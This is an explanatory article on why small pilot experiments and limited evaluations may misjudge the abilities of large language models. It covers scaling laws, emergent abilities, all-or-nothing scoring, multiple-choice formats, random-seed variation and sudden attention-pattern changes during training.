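# Why small-scale experiments may underestimate the capabilities of deployed large models

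## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Some researchers argue that small experiments can make a large language model look weaker than it will be, chiefly because certain abilities appear only above a certain scale. Developers of these models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually test a new idea in a small experiment first. This experiment, called a pilot, uses far less computing or far fewer queries than the target model, the large model whose behaviour they want to predict. Evaluators who check models for dangerous abilities have a similar problem, because they can put only a limited number of questions to a model that will later answer millions of people.

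### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, developers train it on a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 8% for the correct token (as a geometric average), and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%.

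People usually want a language model to answer exam questions or write working code, not just predict web text. Researchers call tests of these abilities downstream tasks. Loss and downstream scores usually improve together, but they are only loosely related. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, explains that a model trained on web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip well before any serious mathematics, so a fall in loss may come mostly from things that nobody is testing.

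Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. Developers run small pilots first because large training runs are expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, note that developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, so they must choose the settings beforehand. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, likewise describe small, cheap experiments as a way to reduce the risk of an expensive run.

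### What a scaling law predicts

To carry results from small models to a large one, developers fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict text. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. The other letters are constants that come out of the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, recovered part of the data from the published plots, found that the original constants fitted it poorly, and arrived at E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With their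 constants the formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

In the table, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.40. Going from 10 billion to 70 billion takes about fifty times the compute and lowers the loss by only 0.16. All the rows use 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that minimises loss for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now train many small models on far more tokens per parameter than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

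Even for loss, such forecasts become less accurate the further they extrapolate. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs in the DeepMind data and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to fifty times the compute. The formula had described the full dataset well, but its predictions for runs left out of the fit were clearly worse, and the error grew with the gap in compute. Their own loss model did better, across gaps of up to a thousandfold.

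A bad extrapolation from small trials also led developers to get less out of their compute than they could have, and this did not depend on any ability appearing suddenly. An influential 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Many of the models behind it had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of downstream tasks. They attributed part of the disagreement to a learning-rate schedule (the plan for how fast the parameters change during training) that Kaplan's team had not matched to the length of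 each run. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, warn more generally that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can each change a scaling study's conclusions.

### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

A smooth loss curve doesn't show how any particular ability will change. Jacob Steinhardt, in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), took up the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Uranium, for example, sets off a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together. Steinhardt saw the same pattern in machine learning, where OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had specifically trained them to. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he restated the thesis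 that scaling alone often gives systems capabilities nobody designed or intended.

He was criticising the habit of forecasting by extending trend lines. He pointed out that trends regularly break, and dated four breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, though he conceded that this list probably leans towards recent and convenient cases. He still saw value in small experiments, and thought that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far if researchers interpret them with care. For example, adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a neural network, were identified in 2013 and remained a problem for the much larger networks that followed.

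A month later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, made the warning about small trials explicit. It described how developers can forecast a model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so the score on it can jump while the average barely changes. The paper compares this to weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. Predictable loss lets a company work out what an improvement will cost, which encourages it to build the large model, but the company may not know what the finished model can do. The paper cautioned that research on harms in smaller models may not reflect what happens in larger ones. Toxicity, one of the harms it measured, was an exception. It rose smoothly with model size, so a developer could have predicted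 the increase from small models.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted it. As scale increases, scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rise.

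One of their cases was arithmetic, tested with sums and differences of three-digit numbers and products of two-digit numbers. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, rose only at about 10²³ FLOP, or 68 billion parameters. On three-digit addition alone, Ganguli and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion model 80% of the time. A developer who had trained models only up to 6 billion parameters and extrapolated from their scores would have forecast a score near zero for the 175-billion model. Current models do such sums easily, but these older results remain the textbook example.

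### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Some abilities are absent from models below a threshold of scale.
2. The trend in scores below the threshold does not reveal that the ability is coming.
3. The small trial lies below the threshold, and the target model lies above it.
4. Therefore the small trial understates the target model.

The argument applies only if an ability has a threshold and the target model will cross it, and it gives no reason to think either is true of any particular ability. Wei and colleagues list dozens of tasks on which the largest models of 2022 still did no better than chance, and they acknowledge that some abilities may never emerge. A failed pilot is therefore weak evidence that the large model will fail, but it gives no reason to expect success.

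Some critics of the conclusion object to how researchers score these tests. They say a finer measure would have shown the small models improving steadily, which would make the trend informative. Another possible objection is that a pilot may be large enough to reach the threshold, and Wei and colleagues themselves provide evidence for this. On 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, a version of Google's later PaLM with only 62 billion scored above chance, possibly because of better training data. A threshold measured on one family of models may therefore be out of date for the next.

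The remaining dispute is over whether small models really lack the abilities, and it predates the papers that made emergence famous.

### The rival view: scale makes existing abilities reliable

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) argued that larger models mostly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have, making them steadier and easier to bring out, and add little that is fundamentally new. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a text will continue, including its writer's mistakes, rather than for giving the right answer, so a prompt can fail to bring out an ability that the model has. Larger models are also better at inferring which task a prompt calls for, and an observer can easily mistake that for greater skill at the task.

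Nost's main evidence was a comparison between GPT-3 and BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT-Large by training it further on examples of each task, whereas GPT-3 saw only some examples in its prompt. The two did about equally well on most of the tasks. Nost thought fine-tuning probably uncovers an existing ability rather than teaching a new one, because adjusting only a small subset of the parameters brings the same benefit. But BERT-Large often had more examples to learn from, and the comparison covers language understanding, not arithmetic, where GPT-3 made its most famous jump in performance.

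GPT-3's failure on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. With a single example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture and suggested training a different kind of model. Nost blamed a badly chosen prompt. Then Google scaled PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and it rose above chance. Wei and colleagues cite this as a case of scale overturning a negative result. PaLM's result shows that a new architecture was unnecessary, but GPT-3's failure could still have come from its size or from the prompt, since a larger model may simply cope better with an unclear prompt.

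Nost published the essay as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it by then. The essay wrongly predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it, since developers now train models to prove new theorems and build entire codebases. This error weakens the claim about scale less than it might seem to, because other things changed besides scale. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* credits much of the progress to training data closer to the skills developers want, and notes that tiny models now outperform massive ones from a few years ago.

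The disagreement matters in practice for anyone running a pilot. If the small model has the ability but doesn't show it, better prompts or some fine-tuning should bring it out. If the model lacks the ability, these methods won't help, and only testing a larger or better-trained model will show whether the ability appears there.

### Three ways to misread a small trial

The error described so far is about the level of an ability. A developer measures a score near zero in a small-scale experiment and expects the same from the target model.

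A developer can also misjudge the value of a training method. Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, is now routine. But in the experiments that Wei and colleagues review, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at about 68 billion, so a team that had tested it at 8 billion would have had good reason to drop it. Shortly afterwards, other researchers got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, which suggests that the bad result came from the setup as well as the size. Small experiments can just as easily make a method look better than it is at scale. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, assumptions about language that designers build into a model by hand tend to help when it is small and hold it back when it is large. The essay also describes a type of bug that leaks information about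 the token a model is supposed to predict. A small model lacks the capacity to exploit the leak and trains normally, while a large one learns to exploit it and collapses.

A test with too few queries can miss a rare behaviour, whatever the size of the model. If a model does something harmful once in a million queries, a test of a thousand queries has about one chance in a thousand of catching it, even when the testers have the same model the public will use.

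## Are sudden jumps in ability real or a product of the scoring?

Researchers testing a model on addition usually count an answer as right only if every digit is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this all-or-nothing scoring can make scores jump suddenly even while the models improve steadily. If so, the results of a small trial often contain evidence of what a larger model will do, but the scoring hides it.

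### How steady progress becomes a jump

Their explanation starts from pretraining loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. That means p, the probability that a model gives to the correct token, rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer is k tokens long and that the test awards a point only if all k are right. If the chance of getting one token right does not depend on the others, then

share of answers fully right ≈ p^k

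For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer whose pilot models reached a per-token accuracy of p = 0.6 would have seen the share of perfect answers go from 0.1% to 0.6%, and would probably have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

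Small tests make this worse. At p = 0.6, the model gets about one answer in 165 completely right. A test of 100 questions will show no successes about 55% of the time, and at most one about 88% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions would show about six successes on average and would almost never show none. Drawing many answers to each question can also detect such low rates. Schaeffer and colleagues call this the resolution of a test, since a test of N questions can only measure success rates in steps of 1/N. They add that ability will also seem to jump in a model family with few large models, because there are no results between the last small model and the first large one.

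The formula is an approximation because the tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a carrying mistake in addition can make more than one digit of the sum wrong.

### Testing the explanation

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested whether scoring produces the jumps by using arithmetic. Four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When every digit of a four- or five-digit answer had to be right, scores jumped suddenly as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. On that score, the models improved gradually with size. The researchers also generated more test questions and found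 that even the smallest model got more answers fully right than expected by chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model has an independent probability p of getting each token right and therefore a probability p^k of getting all k tokens right.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute how much this shows. They note that the plot of the larger test has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle, and that some of the edit-distance curves are bumpy. The experiment also included no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it could not show how accuracy rose across that 26-fold gap. These objections do not change the finding that the small models scored above zero. That may be the more useful finding for someone reading a pilot, because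 it means a larger test would have detected the ability.

The team could not query other companies' models, so it used their published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five showed a possible jump. Two rules accounted for over 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. One was exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

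Berti and colleagues think the automatic search for jumps was too strict. It would have given four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% a rating of 8.5, when the threshold was 100. This objection doesn't apply to the 92% figure, which comes from the hand-made list. But that figure is a share of all the jumps on the list, so it would also be high if most tasks used those two scoring rules.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, an apparent ability emerged suddenly. The same happened with networks that classified handwritten characters when they earned a point only for getting several characters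 in a row right. These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The team says it is not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### From a smooth score to a whole answer

If the explanation is right, a developer should score pilots with a metric that gives partial credit. But users often need the whole answer to be correct. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724. Edit distance counts only one wrong digit, but the sum is off by 7,000 and would be useless to an accountant.

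In principle, the developer can convert one score into the other by extrapolating p to the size of the target model and raising it to the power k. This may work well enough for short answers, but for long ones a small error in the forecast of p becomes a large error in the result. On a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would get the whole task right 13% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99% would increase that to 37%.

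In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to calculate the length of task a model can finish half the time. This length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. So an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of the tasks a model can handle.

They then checked whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The models ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its running totals right. With a constant accuracy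 of 99% per step, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

Part of the cause was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, accuracy on later turns dropped, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering did not have the problem. The larger models still lasted many more turns than the smaller ones, although first-step scores were high and nearly the same for both. A planner relying on the short test would have underestimated the benefit of size, which was clear only on the long all-or-nothing task.

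### Thresholds that remain on smoother scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply to Schaeffer's team in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of text, and ran twelve tests on copies saved during training. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models' scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; and its Chinese translation.

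Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the threshold after its long training, while 6-billion-parameter models trained on at most 250 billion tokens were still near chance. A small model with a long training run can therefore be a more informative pilot than a larger one that stopped early. Because scaling laws predict loss fairly well, a developer who knows the threshold for a task can estimate when a planned model will cross it. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it, because the scores of models with a loss above 2.2 did not show where it was.

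Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother scores. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (100% on the correct option, 0% on the rest), so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this didn't show any gain in ability. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75 simply because it is less confident. Before the threshold, the real models did no better than 0.75. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) stresses that even a continuous curve can include a practically important crossing from below chance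 to above it.

This matters for the 2023 paper, which used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models. Du's team reply that only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on those tasks, so the smaller ones still lacked the ability. Their reply depends on a guess about how the 2023 paper normalised its scores.

Du's evidence also has gaps. The team did not try a smoother score on either set of maths problems, where a model must get a chain of steps right, so p^k could still explain those two thresholds. Other developers also cannot simply adopt the figure of 2.2, because the loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

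### Multiple choice blurs the trend in its own way

The threshold on MMLU may also be partly due to the question format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answers themselves. A model might assign the highest probability to "iron" when asked what the Earth's core is mostly made of, but still be unable to say that iron is option B. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) treats matching an answer to its letter as a separate skill, called symbol binding.

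In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared scores on the lettered and cloze versions of MMLU. They trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.9% on the lettered version, where guessing gives 25%. On the cloze version they averaged 37.5%, and their scores had risen steadily during training. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) describes the same pattern in a model of 1.6 billion parameters tested on an Arabic exam. When Madaan's team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its lettered score suddenly jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score.

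That jump appeared on a smooth score as well as on accuracy, so rescoring the answers would not have revealed what the models already knew, but changing the question did. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for small trials, although it cannot handle options such as "none of the above".

Du and colleagues point out that RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, improved smoothly in the same models that showed a threshold on MMLU. They think MMLU behaves differently because it is harder. Symbol binding could also contribute to the threshold, and a cloze version of their experiment would help to separate the two factors.

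Schaeffer later found a limit to the remedy he had proposed. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score tracked its training compute. On ARC Challenge, for example, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring by accuracy reduced it further.

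Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A developer would therefore need to know how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale, and these probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right answer. The fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option gets a higher probability than the right one. The Brier score, which had smoothed the LaMDA curves in 2023, brought little or no improvement here.

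The log-probability of the correct answer is easy to extrapolate, but it can rise without the model becoming able to answer the question. Du and colleagues note that a model can raise the probability of right and wrong options together, presumably because it learns what exam answers look like before it learns which ones are true. A score that takes the wrong options into account is closer to the ability users want, but harder for a planner to forecast.

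### What survives of each position

The evidence now indicates that scoring does not explain every jump in ability, and Schaeffer's team never argued that it did. Berti and colleagues list four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which Wei's team found jumps even with partial credit. The translation example is weak evidence, because a well-known jump in French–English translation was measured with BLEU, a score that counts matching runs of words. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU drops sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

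Gu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that wrote *OLMES*, provide a better case of a real jump in the survey. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how many of the facts a model memorised. If the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a smooth score. A pilot below such a threshold would have little hidden progress for a smoother score to detect. Zhao and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, found that training runs differing only in their random seed can split into successes and failures even on a continuous score.

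*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, at the same point in training. This is less direct evidence about what small-scale experiments miss, because the changes occurred during one model's training, not between a small model and a large one.

The opposite claim, that important abilities usually arrive without warning, has not held up well either. Eight of Du's twelve tests improved from the beginning. Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analyzed more than 5,700 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling so many models could hide jumps. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to do arithmetic at very different sizes, so an average over many such model families would rise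 gradually even if each family had jumped.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) summarizes the research as showing that well-chosen metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in downstream scores. It therefore makes sense to rule out the scoring as the cause of a result before attributing it to the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures of the model that change before the visible jump. A developer with a flat result can do all of this without training another model.

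## Why can two small models trained the same way give opposite results?

Training another model of the same size can also change a pilot experiment's result, because every training run involves chance. The parameters start at random values, and the training text arrives in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Two runs with the same design, data and settings but different seeds produce different models, and sometimes only one of them learns a particular skill. Most scaling studies train a single model at each size, so if that model lacks a skill, it's unclear whether models of that size can't learn it or this one missed it by chance.

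### Hundreds of copies of the same model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much the seed matters by training hundreds of copies of very small language models. They trained 250 models of each size to count from one number to another, and 200 of each size to add. For counting, the training sequences were at most 30 numbers long and the test sequences were 60. For addition, the numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. They marked an answer correct only if all of it was right.

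At many sizes the models split into two clusters, one scoring high on the longer problems and one scoring low. As the models grew, the share in the high cluster rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one once successes outnumbered failures. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get a score close to the most common one, and so will usually see a jump.

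Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. If we train one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. That happens about a third of the time. Otherwise the threshold appears somewhere else, or the skill seems to appear and disappear as size increases. In the counting results from Zhao's team, the models with seed 93 improved suddenly as size increased, while those with seed 205 improved almost in a straight line. A seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so the points on each curve were independent draws.

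All-or-nothing scoring can create jumps, so the team also scored each answer on a continuous measure, the model's loss on the answer's worst token. The addition models still formed two clusters, and so did the counting models, though their failures were more spread out.

### Does the split appear outside toy arithmetic?

The team next used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time. The models again fell into clusters around the proportion of exam questions at which MMLU scores rose sharply. The loss on the exam answers was also clustered, and it separated groups of weak models that had similar accuracy. The loss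 on the training text formed a single smooth hump, so a developer watching only that loss could not have told that some copies had learned to answer the exam and others had not.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that skills compete for capacity in a small model, and that the starting weights and data order influence which skills it learns. They observed such competition directly in a grammar experiment, where they trained small models from scratch, 80 per setting, to turn statements into questions. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can't swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can't swim bark?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, producing "can't the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules.

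On test sentences that distinguished the rules, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The larger models did better overall, but a developer who trained only one of each size could, by bad luck, have concluded that extra layers destroyed the ability.

Results on a counting task could mislead in a similar way. When the team widened models with four layers, the average score fell before it rose again, because the share of runs that succeeded temporarily dropped. Among successful models alone, the average score kept improving. Someone who trained a few models at two widths could therefore have concluded that scale made models worse at the task.

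### The smallest size that can learn a skill

The "threshold" in the argument about small trials can refer to two different model sizes. One is the smallest size at which any run can learn the skill, which Zhao and colleagues call the skill's minimum capacity. The other is the size at which most runs learn it, which can be considerably larger.

For addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head determines how much each token draws on every earlier one.) Successes became the majority only in larger models. The final version of the study, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, published in 2026, reports the same order across its experiments. The split between successful and failed runs can appear suddenly, but well before most runs succeed.

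Below the minimum capacity, training more copies of the same model does not help. Every one-layer model, however wide, failed to count beyond its training length, although nearly all counted perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. Between the two sizes, a pilot may fail just by chance, and a developer can find the ability by training more copies.

### How many runs it takes to rule out bad luck

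If a share q of runs succeeds, and the runs are independent, then

chance that n runs all fail = (1 − q)^n

If 5% of training runs produce a model with the ability, a single run has a 95% chance of failing to produce one. The chance that every run fails is about 36% with 20 runs and about 5% with 59.

| Share of runs that succeed | One run misses | Five runs all miss | Twenty runs all miss | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
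|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | about one in a million | 5 |

By the same formula, a few failures prove little. If each run had a 26% chance of success, ten runs in a row would still fail about 5% of the time. Three in a row would fail that often even if the chance were 63%.

Averaging the runs can hide the fact that a few of them succeeded. If three of 59 models solve a task perfectly and the rest score zero, the average is 5%, which looks like a weak ability in all of them. The individual scores show that models of this size can solve the task and that larger models will probably succeed more often.

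A model with a tenth of the target's parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, uses about a hundredth of the compute, so 59 such pilots would cost more than half as much as the target run. With a thirtieth of the parameters and text, 59 pilots would cost under 7% as much as the target run, but a smaller share of them would probably succeed, and that share might be zero. Repeating runs can therefore make up for some of the missing size, but only if the model is above the minimum capacity and succeeds often enough that the number of runs needed is affordable.

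Chance also affects whether the large target model learns a skill. Even if 90% of models trained at that size learn it, one in ten will not, and developers rarely train their largest model twice.

### What changes inside a model at the jump

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal difference between models that have a skill and models that don't. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size and copies saved throughout training. In their main task, the model received a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and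 larger models learned it earlier on average.

The skill appeared suddenly within a training run. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, reports that in one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6. Because probability is a continuous score, the jump was not caused by a pass/fail cutoff.

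At the same moment, certain attention heads went from attending roughly evenly over the text to focusing on a few tokens. One focused on the token just before the current one, and another on the matching place in the first copy of the string. Together they let the model find its position in the first copy and read off what came next.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the team copied them from the model saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it, leaving everything else in the earlier model unchanged. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier model therefore already had nearly everything it needed to complete the string except the right attention patterns. The result held on three further tasks, including one that requires identifying which of two people is receiving something. However, the main tests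 used a single prompt per task, and when the team tried other strings of numbers, the same model learned them at different times. A score averaged over many strings could therefore rise more gradually than the individual jumps.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) explains mathematically why such a pattern takes so long to appear and then appears so fast. In its simplified model, the right answer depends on only one of T tokens. Attention is spread equally at first, so the relevant token gets a weight of 1/T and barely affects the output. The model has to learn both which token to attend to and how to use its information. Each is of little use without the other, so progress is slow at first. Once both have improved a little, each speeds up the other and the error falls quickly.

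The length of the initial plateau was roughly proportional to T × √d, where T is the length of the text and d is the number of values that describe each token. Doubling T therefore roughly doubled the plateau. In a more realistic two-layer model, doubling T lengthened the plateau by about 74%. A pilot that stops during the plateau looks like a failure even if the model was about to learn the skill. In that case, longer training might help more than a new seed or a larger model.

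This theory explains the delay but not why some seeds escape it sooner. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches for a useful pattern from its own random starting point, so a larger model, which usually has more heads, has more chances to find one. They tested the idea on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on a fixed set of input bits. More heads consistently improved the results, and 128 tiny heads could solve the task within the same total width as a few large ones. The task was hardest when about half the input bits mattered, which is also when there are the most possible sets. With 16 input bits, there are 560 possible sets of three and 12,870 of eight. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right bits, the plateau disappeared. Adding layers made no difference or made the models worse.

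An earlier theoretical result by Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, supports treating size and luck as partly interchangeable. They studied a puzzle in which a network must discover which few of many switches control a light bulb. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved an upper limit on the chance that a run succeeds. This limit is roughly proportional to the product of the numbers of parameters, training steps and training examples, divided by the number of possible sets of switches. Halving the network's size therefore halves the limit, and twice as many attempts can compensate. In their experiments, with 50 runs per setting, wider networks could also succeed with fewer examples.

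Luck seems to affect when a model learns skills more than the order in which it learns them. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the point at which models learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 training steps across three random seeds, but they still learned easy tasks first.

### How much chance matters in ordinary language models

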